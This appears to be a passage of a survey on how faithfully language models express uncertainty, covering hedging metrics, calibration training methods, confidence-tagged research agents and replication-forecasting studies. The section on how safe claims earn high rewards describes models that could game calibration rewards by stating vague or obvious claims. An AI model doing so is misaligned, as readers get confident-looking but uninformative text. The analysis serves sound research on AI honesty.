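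Gani and colleagues found that training two ordinary models on long reasoning traces made their wording less faithful to their internal confidence. On SuperGPQA, the decisiveness of the Llama model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence as estimated from activations rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score (cMFG*), calculated with that confidence estimate, fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The Qwen model changed in the same direction. After training, both models wrote much longer traces full of hesitation and second thoughts, but their confidence did not fall correspondingly.

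Part of this fall in decisiveness may come from the judge. In one of its examples, a sentence made up only of questions scores 0.011. A reasoning model that writes "Is that right?" makes no claim, but the step would probably still score near zero. Research reports contain few such questions, so the result may not apply to them.

Other kinds of training had different effects. With the token-probability estimate, Qwen3-8B scored 0.55 for faithfulness on Humanity's Last Exam. The 8B DeepSeek model, which starts from the same base model but was trained on a larger model's traces, scored 0.79. The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.74, slightly below the 8B DeepSeek model.

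The prompts that had helped ordinary models left average cMFG* almost unchanged under all three estimates, but they often made the answers more accurate. On AIME, the MetaFaith prompt combined with a request to express confidence raised the 8B model's accuracy from 63% to 77%, while its cMFG* under the activation estimate fell from 0.79 to 0.78.

This result is only indirect evidence against the MetaFaith prompt, because the prompt tells the model to hedge its *answers*, whereas Gani and colleagues scored the reasoning before the answer. They also combined it with an instruction aimed at the reasoning itself, and that instruction didn't help on its own either. They did not measure the wording of the final answers, so it is unknown whether the prompts improved the text seen by someone who reads only the finished report. Training can also change a model's wording, and may do so more reliably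 than a prompt.

### The verdict depends on the estimate

On the same traces, the 8B model was more faithful than the 32B model according to estimates from activations and token probabilities, but slightly less faithful according to resampling.

The measured link between wording and confidence also depends on how confidence is estimated. Across whole traces, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 with token probabilities and 0.10 with resampling. Across single steps, it was 0.45 with token probabilities, 0.21 with activations and 0.16 with resampling. The correlations with token probabilities may be higher partly because hesitant wording itself lowers the token score, since a hesitant sentence can continue in many ways. They therefore do not necessarily show that token probabilities come closest to what the model believes.

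In the researchers' example from LegalBench, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence from a court opinion overruled an earlier decision, and correctly answered no. Its reasoning was cautious, with a decisiveness of 0.565, and included the remark that missing details of earlier cases made the matter speculative.

| Estimate | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.726 | 0.747 |
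| Token probabilities | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| Resampling | 0.880 | 0.615 |

Depending on the estimate, the model either described its doubts fairly well or sounded much less sure than it was.

Liu and colleagues found even larger differences in ordinary models. On PopQA, without any instruction to hedge, Llama 3.1 8B had a cMFG of 0.59 when confidence was estimated by resampling, 0.37 when the model stated its confidence as a number, and 0.13 when confidence was the probability the model gave to its answer being true. But a model that always sounds certain should get about 0.5 under any estimate if all ten groups contain answers. Scores as low as 0.13 probably come partly from how the calculation treats empty groups, the problem cMFG* was designed to avoid.

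Even small choices within one method can change the faithfulness score. The 2024 paper counts only contradictions against a claim, while Liu and colleagues count an unclear case as half. In the earlier resampling example, the same five answers gave explanation (3) a confidence of 0.38 from entailment and 0.78 from non-contradiction. An unqualified "because" would therefore have a faithfulness of 0.38 or 0.78, depending on which measure is used.

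Anyone who reports that a model is faithful should therefore say which estimate they used, and preferably show that a second one agrees.

### Whether models have a code of their own

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. If "perhaps" always accompanied a confidence of 0.8, a regular user could learn to read it that way. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

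For each hedging word, the researchers averaged the model's internal confidence, again estimated by resampling, over all the sentences containing that word. They then used this average to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with that word. The typical error was 0.08–0.16 on new questions from the same set and 0.12–0.29 on questions from a different set. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who learned what the model meant by "probably" from trivia questions could easily misread it in a scientific report.

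A model can have a small error even if its hedges are uninformative. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence hardly differed from one hedge to another. If every hedge goes with nearly the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but readers learn almost nothing from the choice of hedge.

Most of the models kept their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next only when sentences with no hedge were included, as if "no hedge" were another word. Liu and Cohan included these sentences, and the rank correlation between sets was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Without them, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception and stayed at 0.78. For most models, then, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but little from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

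### Faithful and still wrong

A model whose wording perfectly matched its internal confidence could still make false claims. On Humanity's Last Exam, the 8B model's average decisiveness of 0.68 fell within the range of its three internal confidence estimates, 0.65–0.73. Its cMFG* scores there were close to its averages over all five tests, so by this measure it was about as faithful on questions it nearly always got wrong as on questions it usually got right.

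In one of the story problems, Emily moves a logbook from an aircraft's passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard without Charles seeing, and the question is where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three short steps and wrongly chose the dashboard. Resampling gave it a confidence of 1.0 because it gave the same answer every time. The 8B model took 147 steps to reach the right answer, with a confidence of only 0.535. If both models had matched their wording to these estimates, the wrong answer would have sounded much more certain than the right one.

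Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can remove. They still argue for faithfulness as a goal, because the obvious alternative, withholding doubtful answers, also withholds many correct ones. In their simulation, a model is wrong 25% of the time and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical of current methods. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model must withhold 52% of its correct answers. A model that hedged faithfully could give all its correct answers and mark the doubtful ones.

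They also argue that faithfulness should be achievable because it requires a model's wording to match only its internal state, not the outside world. The results from Gani and colleagues make this argument less convincing, because if three reasonable estimates of the internal state differ for the same text, it is unclear what the wording should match.

The case for faithful hedging is strongest when a model's errors vary from one answer to the next, because its low confidence then helps identify its mistakes. But errors in research explanations can easily be systematic. If they are, a faithful "because" in explanation (3) would mean only that the model would probably give the same explanation again.

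## Training models to state a confidence for each claim

Training can give a model new information about when it is likely to be wrong, which prompting it to hedge does not. The methods below differ mainly in whether they train the model to state confidences that help readers make predictions, match a fact-checker's verdict, or match a signal from the model itself. Training requires access to a model's weights, so the tests use open models, none with more than 14 billion parameters.

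### Rewarding text that helps readers predict

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judge a text by the predictions people make after reading it. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* for a reader if its texts lead that reader to calibrated predictions about related questions. For example, if a doctor reads many of the model's case notes and is then 70% sure of each diagnosis, about 70% of those diagnoses should be right.

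Llama 2 7B was trained in two stages. First, the model wrote several paragraphs for the same prompt, and Claude 2 merged them into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim had appeared. Fine-tuning on the merged paragraphs taught the model to state confidence in each claim based on how often it would make that claim across repeated samples.

The next stage used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The model wrote a paragraph about the subject of a trivia question. Two small models then stood in for a reader: one listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. The main part of the reward was:

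reward = log(probability the reader gives to the correct answer)

In one test paragraph, the trained model gave a 70% chance that HEXA is the gene most often mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, which it is. If a reader adopted that figure, the reward would be log 0.7, or −0.36. In another paragraph, the model gave the correct type of enzyme only a 10% chance, which would lead to a reward of −2.30 if the reader adopted it.

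This reward is highest on average when the model states its actual chance of being right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 70% of the time. Stating 70% earns −0.61 on average, while stating 95% earns −0.94 and stating 50% earns −0.69.

The table compares the model after each stage with one trained by reinforcement learning only to give correct answers. In most of these tests, Claude 2 acted as the reader and was told to ignore what it already knew. The biography test instead scored each claim.

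| Test | Trained for correctness: accuracy | ECE | First stage: accuracy | ECE | Both stages: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 0.367 | 61.0% | 0.166 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1% | 0.439 | 54.9% | 0.313 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.5% | 0.389 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| Biographies (single claims) | 39.9% | 0.601 | 44.5% | 0.301 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

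Human readers gave similar results on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.116 after both stages and 0.404 for the model trained for correctness.

That comparison overstates the method's benefit. The model trained for correctness almost never hedged, so its ECE is just its error rate, and almost any hedging would have lowered it. A fairer baseline is the untrained model prompted with eight examples of hedged paragraphs. Its ECE was 0.324 on SciQ and 0.476 on BioASQ, so training still helped.

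The trained model remained far too confident on biomedical questions. Only 39% of its answers were right, but readers gave them an average probability of about 73%, assuming nearly all of the model's calibration error was overconfidence.

### Rewarding an accurate score for each sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. Their method, LoVeC, needs only one answer and no separate step to extract claims. It processed a test set of 792 prompts about 20 times faster than LUQ, an earlier score based on resampling.

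The reward for each sentence also uses logarithms:

reward ∝ 1 + [f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)] / R

Here c is the stated confidence and f is the fact-checker's score for the sentence, both rescaled to between 0 and 1, and R is a constant. For a completely false sentence, the part in square brackets is −2.30 if the model writes 9. If the model writes 10, the program limits it to about −13.8 because log 0 is infinite.

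The researchers used two training methods. In *GRPO*, the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from those whose reward is above the group's average. A frozen copy of the model checked the answers against supplied evidence. In *DPO*, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Both answers contained the same sentences, but the better one had GPT-4o's fact-checking scores and the other had random wrong scores.

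The training data were descriptions of people, places, products and other subjects that users had mentioned to chatbots, taken from the WildHallu dataset. The tests used descriptions of other WildHallu subjects, biographies, and descriptions of subjects from PopQA. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B when it scored fixed texts. "Ranking" is the rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

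| Method | WildHallu: ECE | Ranking | Biographies: ECE | Ranking | PopQA: ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.221 | 0.134 | 0.253 | 0.108 | 0.221 | 0.183 |
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.638 | 0.232 | 0.625 |
| Fine-tuning on correct scores | 0.152 | 0.511 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.259 | 0.527 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.025 | 0.570 | 0.042 | 0.647 | 0.062 | 0.628 |
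| LoVeC with DPO | 0.050 | 0.604 | 0.073 | 0.656 | 0.017 | 0.631 |

LoVeC is much better calibrated than LUQ but ranks sentences only slightly better. Rescaling LUQ's scores with some labelled examples might have closed much of the calibration gap, so LoVeC's clearest advantage is speed. The two methods make partly different mistakes, and averaging their scores raised the rank correlation by about 0.05.

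Scoring a whole sentence works poorly for an argument because the score doesn't show which part of the sentence is uncertain. A score of 5 for explanation (3) in the invented argument could mean that the whole sentence is uncertain, or that the error rate did fall but for another reason.

### Rewarding correct claims and leaving out weak ones

CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), has the model list separate claims before it answers, reason about each one, and give it a confidence from 0 to 1. A program then drops every claim below a cut-off (0.8 in the main tests), and the model writes an answer from the remaining claims with their confidences attached.

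Training starts with examples of this format and rewards for claims that are relevant, verifiable and faithful to the model's reasoning. The model then learns calibration through DPO. Each pair contains the same claims, and in the preferred version another model has corrected the confidences to fit a fact-checker's verdicts. Only after that does GRPO reward correct claims:

reward = Σ (z − 0.6), where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one

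A correct claim adds 0.4 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. With the example confidences for the invented argument, the measurement (2) would add 0.30 on average, while the explanation (3) would subtract 0.10 and the prediction (4) 0.30. Training on research reports with this reward would therefore teach a model to stop offering explanations and predictions of that kind, even if it labelled them honestly.

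The reward also requires at least about 70% of the claims to be verifiable. If the checker rejected the prediction (4) and the recommendation (5) as unverifiable, only 60% of the claims in the invented argument would pass, and the whole answer would get −1.

Liu and Wang tested CURE with Llama-3.1-8B on biographies and two broader sets of factual prompts, LongFact and FactBench. CURE raised accuracy over the untrained model from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact. On FactBench, whose prompts often cause factual errors, CURE reached 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for an earlier method that rewards factual accuracy.

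Much of this improvement probably comes from dropping claims. On biographies, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 64.7% during the calibration stage, even though the pairs in that stage differed only in their confidences. This makes sense if better confidences helped the cut-off remove false claims.

The confidences improved less consistently. AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact, compared with scores from the untrained model's token probabilities. On biographies, it fell from 0.691 to 0.676, and ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189.

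Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together. As training made more claims correct, the model learned to give almost every claim high confidence, with about 95% of its scores above 0.9. Accuracy was nearly as good as with separate stages, at 83.9% on FactBench, but AUROC was at most 0.621. They suggest that rewarding whole answers provides too little information about any single confidence score, because differences in how many claims are correct affect the reward far more than differences in calibration. The DPO pairs avoid this by keeping the claims the same.

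### Teaching a model to report its own signal

A model can also learn to hedge without anyone checking whether its answers are correct. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how often the other samples did not contradict each answer. They then added a hedge to each answer to match its level of agreement. An answer with an agreement of 0.6 got "likely", for example, and one with 0.35 got "somewhat doubtful". Finally, they fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers.

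Training the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to hedge within its sentences raised its faithfulness score (cMFG) on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78. The model scored only 0.58 when it was instructed to express uncertainty instead. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

Calling every answer "about even" would score 0.75, but this model used a wide range of hedges. Assigning the same mix of hedges to its answers at random would score only about 0.63, so its wording carried information about its confidence.

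The model's answers could still be confusing. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. It described more than half of its PopQA answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". A reader would probably take such wording as evidence against the answer given, when it means only that the model's samples disagreed.

In research text, the same training would reproduce the weaknesses of resampling in the model's wording. Suppose three true causes each came up in a third of the samples. If the checker treated them as contradictory, the model would learn to call each one "somewhat doubtful", while an error that appeared in every sample would be stated as certain.

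*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses activations instead of agreement. It trains a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model's answer is correct, using the activations just after the model finishes its reasoning. The method depends on correctness only through the probe, which was trained on answers marked right or wrong.

The researchers then generated 20 answers to each training question and replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score. For example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York, rather than Glasgow, as the first UK city to be European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe gave York 66, so they changed the number both in the reasoning and at the end, and left the wrong answer in place. They used another model to remove examples whose wording clashed with the new number. They fine-tuned a base model from the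 same family on the remaining examples, so users of the finished model don't need access to its activations.

This lowered the ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA. On three other sets of factual questions, average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Labeling every answer to a question with the average of that question's probe scores lowered the average ECE further, to 0.099.

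A single label per question works better, which suggests that the probe mainly detects whether the model can answer a question. It is poor at identifying which of several answers is right. When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B. Choosing the highest-scoring answer was about as accurate as choosing the most common one. Rival explanations for one experimental result are much like rival answers to one question, so a model trained this way might lower its confidence on difficult subjects without identifying which explanation to doubt.

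### Making the claim less specific

People often express doubt by being less specific. Someone unsure whether an event happened in 2019 or 2020 can say "around 2020". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) applies this idea to model answers.

Their program samples 100 answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. It starts a set with the most common answer, then repeatedly adds the answers closest to it in meaning. If the most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent. Each time the set grows, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers it. The program then uses labelled examples to determine what share of the samples a claim must cover to reach a target accuracy, with a statistical guarantee related to conformal filtering.

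The example below, with invented shares, shows how this might work for prediction (4), that the same improvement will appear in models a hundred times larger.

| Sampled answers covered | Share of samples | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| The same improvement | 30% | "The same improvement will appear in much larger models" |
| The same or smaller | 55% | "Larger models will improve, but by no more than the small one" |
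| Any improvement | 70% | "Larger models will make fewer arithmetic errors" |
| Any improvement or no change | 90% | "Larger models will not get worse at arithmetic" |
| All answers | 100% | "The effect on larger models could go either way" |

The third version could still be useful to a developer. The fourth is safer but no longer supports the recommendation (5), because removing duplicates costs money and might achieve nothing. A report could state two levels at once by saying that larger models will probably improve, but perhaps not by as much.

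This works because the possible answers, unlike most explanations, lie on a scale. Explanation (3) could become "the error rate fell because of some change in the training data". That is almost certainly true, because the experiment changed only the data, but it would tell the reader nothing new.

Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range on SimpleQA and Natural Questions, two sets of short factual questions. It was close to the range's lower limit, so the rewriting was not needlessly vague. Labelled examples for the prediction (4) would be as scarce as they are for conformal filtering.

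Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to rewrite single claims directly and tested it on biographies. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level. For a less famous person, it changed "born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994", and at a higher confidence level to "born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The last version is almost meaningless, but their scoring deliberately does not penalise vagueness.

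### How safe claims can earn a high reward

Logarithmic scoring encourages honest confidence in a given claim, but it doesn't encourage claims worth reading, so a model that chooses its own claims can score well by stating the obvious. "Removing duplicates changes the training data" is certainly true, so a model can give it full confidence and get a penalty of 0, the best possible score. If the model honestly gives the explanation (3) a confidence of 50%, it gets a penalty of 0.69 whether or not the explanation is true.

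Band and colleagues' method offers the best protection against vague claims, because a paragraph that never names the answer leaves the reader unable to predict it and earns a poor reward. However, the reward covers only one question per paragraph. In a paragraph about metalloids, the trained model usefully stated 70% confidence in that term, but ended by saying it was sure that a term for such elements exists. Band and colleagues also attribute part of the model's higher accuracy on biographies to less precise claims.

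LoVeC's DPO pairs remove the incentive to change the content, because both versions contain the same sentences. Vaguer writing also can't explain the results for fixed texts in the table above. With GRPO, a model chooses its own sentences and gets a small bonus for correct ones. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of length, factual accuracy, variety of meaning, or vocabulary. These checks would catch a model that repeats itself or writes very little, but one could pass all four and still replace dates with phrases such as "in the late twentieth century".

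CURE is more exposed, since every correct claim adds 0.4, however obvious it is. Liu and Wang counter this by requiring relevance and by testing how many facts from a reference list the answers cover. They report that coverage stayed competitive with the untrained model's. But one of the worked examples used to create the training data gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before the Haymarket Riot, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed "several". With a cut-off of 0.8, only the vague version would reach the reader.

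The two methods that train a model on its own confidence signal give it little incentive to be vague, because they change only the hedges or numbers, not the answers. Eikema and colleagues also compared the distribution of answers before and after training and found that it had shifted very little.

### How far the tests go beyond encyclopedic facts

| Method | Tests other than biographies and encyclopedic facts |
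|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | Science exam questions and expert-written biomedical questions, each with a known answer |
| LoVeC | None; WildHallu covers a wider range of subjects but asks for factual descriptions |
| CURE | Broader factual prompts in FactBench and LongFact |
| Eikema and colleagues | None; only short factual answers |
| Xi and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions, and competition-style mathematics for the probe alone |
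| Jiang and colleagues | None; short factual answers and biography claims |

None of these tests involves a contested judgement. Band and colleagues filter out subjective claims before scoring biographies, and CURE penalises answers with too many unverifiable claims. In mathematics, the probe's scores still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but they were no longer calibrated.

Rewarding text for the accuracy of its readers' predictions could extend to research more easily than the other approaches, because the questions don't have to be about facts already in an encyclopedia. A developer could ask readers of the invented argument whether a particular larger model will make fewer arithmetic errors, run the experiment, and reward the text based on how accurate their predictions were. That would train the confidence stated for the prediction (4). It would do less to train the confidence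 stated for the explanation (3), since a reader could predict well from a false account of why the error rate fell.

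## Tests on research reports and published research findings

Few claims in a new research report are already known to be true or false, so it is hard to test whether an AI system's confidence in them is justified. Researchers have mostly tested confidence on related material instead: short questions that a research agent might look up, published findings that other scientists later tried to replicate, and pairs of research ideas or proposals.

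### A research agent that tags its sentences

A *deep research agent* searches the web and writes a report from what it finds. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes one that puts a confidence score after many of its statements.

The system splits a topic into sections and writes search queries for each. A search model answers each query by repeatedly thinking, searching and reading, and gives a confidence score, apparently out of 10, in most steps. GPT-4o plans and writes the report, which shows the scores as tags next to its statements.

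The confidence scores come from a small extra output attached to the search model. The two are trained together to make answers accurate and confidence appropriate. Yuan and colleagues say each score measures how well the evidence found so far supports the current conclusion, not the probability that the answer is right.

In their example, the agent researches the investment principles of the Chinese investor Duan Yongping. Its confidence was 3 after the first search and rose to 8 when it opened a page with a single sentence listing three principles. The final answer got a single score of 7, which covered the three principles, a rule about how cheap a company must be, a hundredfold return on NetEase shares, and the share of Apple in Duan's portfolio.

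The report has more tags, but they don't distinguish the claims very well. In the section on the investor Charlie Munger, all eight tags are 3 or 4. The method has no separate step for rating each sentence, so the tags may mostly reflect how well a whole search went.

The tags also conflict with the paper's commentary, which counts scores above 6 as high and cites Warren Buffett's preference for companies with lasting advantages, such as Coca-Cola, as a high-confidence claim. In the printed report, the statement about lasting advantages has a score of 5 and the one about Coca-Cola has a 3.

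Yuan and colleagues tested the search model and the reports separately:

| What they tested | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to multiple-choice science questions | Accuracy | 61.6% | 54.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Answers to search questions | Normalised ECE (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Reports on 100 research tasks | Quality score | 34.1 | 48.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research |

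Only the second test concerns confidence, and the method did barely better on it than an ordinary model. The quality score covers comprehensiveness, insight, readability and whether a report follows its instructions. None of the tests checked whether statements tagged 8 were right more often than statements tagged 3. The abstract says the method increases users' trust, but the experiments did not measure trust.

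### Confidence before and after the answer

In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask a search agent for a confidence score after its last search but before it answers (*evidence confidence*), and for another after it answers (*answer confidence*). The agent has the same documents both times.

Without special training, evidence confidence and answer confidence were both far too high, but evidence confidence was better calibrated. For Qwen2.5-7B, the expected calibration error was 0.557 for evidence confidence and 0.633 for answer confidence. Neither score was good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.570 and 0.581, respectively.

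The second number also seems to depend on the first. The researchers took cases where the agent answered wrongly and replaced its activations at the evidence-confidence number with the average from cases where it answered correctly. This raised the expected answer confidence by up to 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 9. The same change at the end of the answer raised it by at most 0.07. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the agent partly reuses its earlier number instead of judging the answer afresh.

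DualStake trains both numbers with the same reward:

reward = (2q − 1) × c

Here q measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and c is the stated confidence, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. Despite their names, both numbers are therefore trained to predict whether the answer is correct, not whether a document supports a claim or is reliable.

This reward doesn't favour honest probabilities, unlike the logarithmic one that Band and colleagues used. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.4 times the stated confidence, so stating 0.7 earns 0.28, while stating 0.9 earns 0.36. If the chance is 30%, the best choice is the minimum, 0.1. The agent learns to sort its answers into likely and unlikely ones, but has no reason to state its actual probability for each.

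On Qwen2.5-7B, DualStake raised average AUROC from 0.552 to 0.712 and lowered ECE from 0.518 to 0.178 compared with training for correctness alone, with almost no change in accuracy. Simple rescaling did slightly better on ECE (0.151), but its AUROC was only 0.538. DualStake's Brier score was 0.220, only slightly better than the score of about 0.23 it would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 0.375, since 37.5% of its answers were correct.

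All eight test sets consist of questions with short answers, such as names and dates. The agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and wrote no reports.

### A well-supported claim can still be false

A source can contain a finding without the finding being right, as with the citation (1) in the invented argument about duplicate documents. The probability that the finding is right also depends on how reliable the source is:

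P(finding is right) = P(source reports it) × P(right | source reports it) + P(source does not) × P(right | source does not)

Suppose a checker is 98% sure that a cited paper reports a result, and 55% of results reported in similar papers hold up. If the result has a 30% chance of being right when the paper doesn't report it, its overall chance of being right is 0.98 × 0.55 + 0.02 × 0.30, or about 0.55. Tagging the sentence "98%" would correctly give the chance that the paper reports the result but badly overstate the chance that the result is right.

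The two measures are closer for some claims than for others. A transcript is nearly enough to verify a claim about what Duan Yongping advised, but a developer who wants to know whether removing duplicates works needs more than proof that a paper reports it.

### Strength, scope and status as outputs

A single confidence score also can't show that a weaker version of a claim would be acceptable. Li proposes that AI research systems output each claim as a structured object with four parts: the hypothesis, the strength of the assertion, the conditions under which it holds, and its status, such as "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated".

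In this framework, evidence *licenses* a claim if it covers everything that a claim of that strength requires. The seven dimensions for judging evidence include how directly it tests the claim, whether it is independent of the system that made the claim, whether others can reproduce it, and whether there are failed cases. A true claim may be unlicensed for lack of evidence, and new evidence may later count against a licensed claim.

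To calibrate a claim, a system considers all its weaker versions and keeps the strongest ones that the evidence supports. There may be several, because some versions can't be ranked by strength. For example, "removing duplicates reduced errors in this model" is firmer but narrower than "removing duplicates may reduce errors in small models."

Li also sets out a ladder of seven levels, from a bare hypothesis to a claim that a result is ready for practical use. Applied by hand to the invented argument, it might give:

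| Claim | What the ladder asks for | What the argument offers | Wording it might allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2) Own measurement | A controlled experiment with statistics | One experiment, with no test for chance | "Errors fell from 40% to 34% in our experiment" |
| (3) Causal explanation | Tests that change the supposed cause, with controls | Neither | "Less memorisation is one possible reason" |
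| (4) Prediction | Results from several settings, with stated limits | Results from small models only | "Larger models might also improve" |
| (5) Recommendation | Evidence of benefits and constraints in real use | None | "A trial on a larger model may be worthwhile" |

The framework also covers claims that a text implies but doesn't state. If the invented report were titled "Removing duplicates teaches models arithmetic", the title would suggest (3) and (4) even if every sentence in the text hedged them. Methods that score only extracted sentences would miss what the title implies.

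Li proposes a framework rather than reporting an experiment, and includes a small simulation only to illustrate it. Each field has to decide what its levels require, and Li doesn't test whether two people, or two models, would put the same claim on the same level. The levels also aren't probabilities. Prediction (4) could be very likely for reasons outside the argument and still be poorly supported by this experiment.

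### Published claims that others tried to replicate

Scientists sometimes repeat a published study with new data, which gives its main claim something close to a known outcome. SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, repeated studies on a large scale in the social and behavioural sciences and also had people and algorithms assess the claims.

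*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Of these claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the usual test, which requires a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The rate was 49.3% when each paper counted equally.

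Replication outcomes are much less clear-cut than a birthplace or a matrix entry. The researchers judged success in thirteen ways, and the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the method. A forecaster who gave every claim a 55% chance of replicating would be almost perfectly calibrated by the usual test but off by about 26 percentage points by the strictest one.

A claim can also replicate even though the original study overstated the size of the effect. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, so some of the claims that replicated were probably right about the direction of an effect but wrong about its size. Some shrinkage was expected because the researchers selected only positive results.

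The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises two ways to check a study without repeating it. When researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data, they got at least approximately the same result for 74% of 143 papers. When independent analysts chose their own methods for 100 papers, 74% of their analyses led to the same conclusion as the original. The different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a score that predicts one of them well may predict another poorly.

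None of these checks would settle an explanation such as (3), because repeating the experiment would confirm only the measurement (2).

### How well people and machines predicted replication

SCORE collected human forecasts in two ways. *Replication Markets* ran surveys and prediction markets, in which people traded on whether claims would replicate. *repliCATS* had groups discuss each claim and combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts with the results of 37 replication studies. Both methods had a median AUROC of 0.76. Median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups.

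People can evidently tell stronger claims from weaker ones to some extent. But 37 outcomes are too few to say which method is better, since the difference between 73% and 68% is two claims.

The programme's algorithms did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems designed to predict human experts' judgements of a claim, using methods such as simulated prediction markets and analysis of papers' features and argument structure. Their scores were modestly calibrated to the experts' judgements but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

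### Three rounds of a prediction challenge

The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that coordinated the SCORE replications, then invited outside teams to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round. For each claim, teams received the text, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use language models or any other automated method, and they had hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects for training.

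The baseline forecast was 50% for every claim, which always gives a Brier score of 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* lets readers compare all three rounds. The last column shows how much more often claims in the top fifth of confidence scores replicated than claims in the bottom fifth.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 50% for every claim | Claims that replicated | Gap between highest and lowest fifth |
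|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 55% | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 46% | 32 points |

Before round two, the organisers released the outcomes from round one for training. This probably helped, because the claims in both rounds came from the same programme. But seven of the 15 teams were new, and returning teams could have changed their methods, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the released outcomes.

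The improvement was modest. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports median AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.66 and median accuracies of 51% and 63%. The table slightly overstates the teams' performance because it counts only each team's best-scoring set of forecasts. Before round three, the Center for Open Science said that forecasts would need Brier scores consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of evaluating research.

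The third round shows how a fair ranking can still give poor probabilities. The Brier score has three components:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

*Uncertainty* is r(1 − r), where r is the share of claims that replicated. It is close to 0.25 when about half the claims replicate. *Resolution* measures how far the replication rate differs between claims with high and low scores. In round three, resolution fell somewhat, but calibration seems to have been the bigger problem, because the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than forecast.

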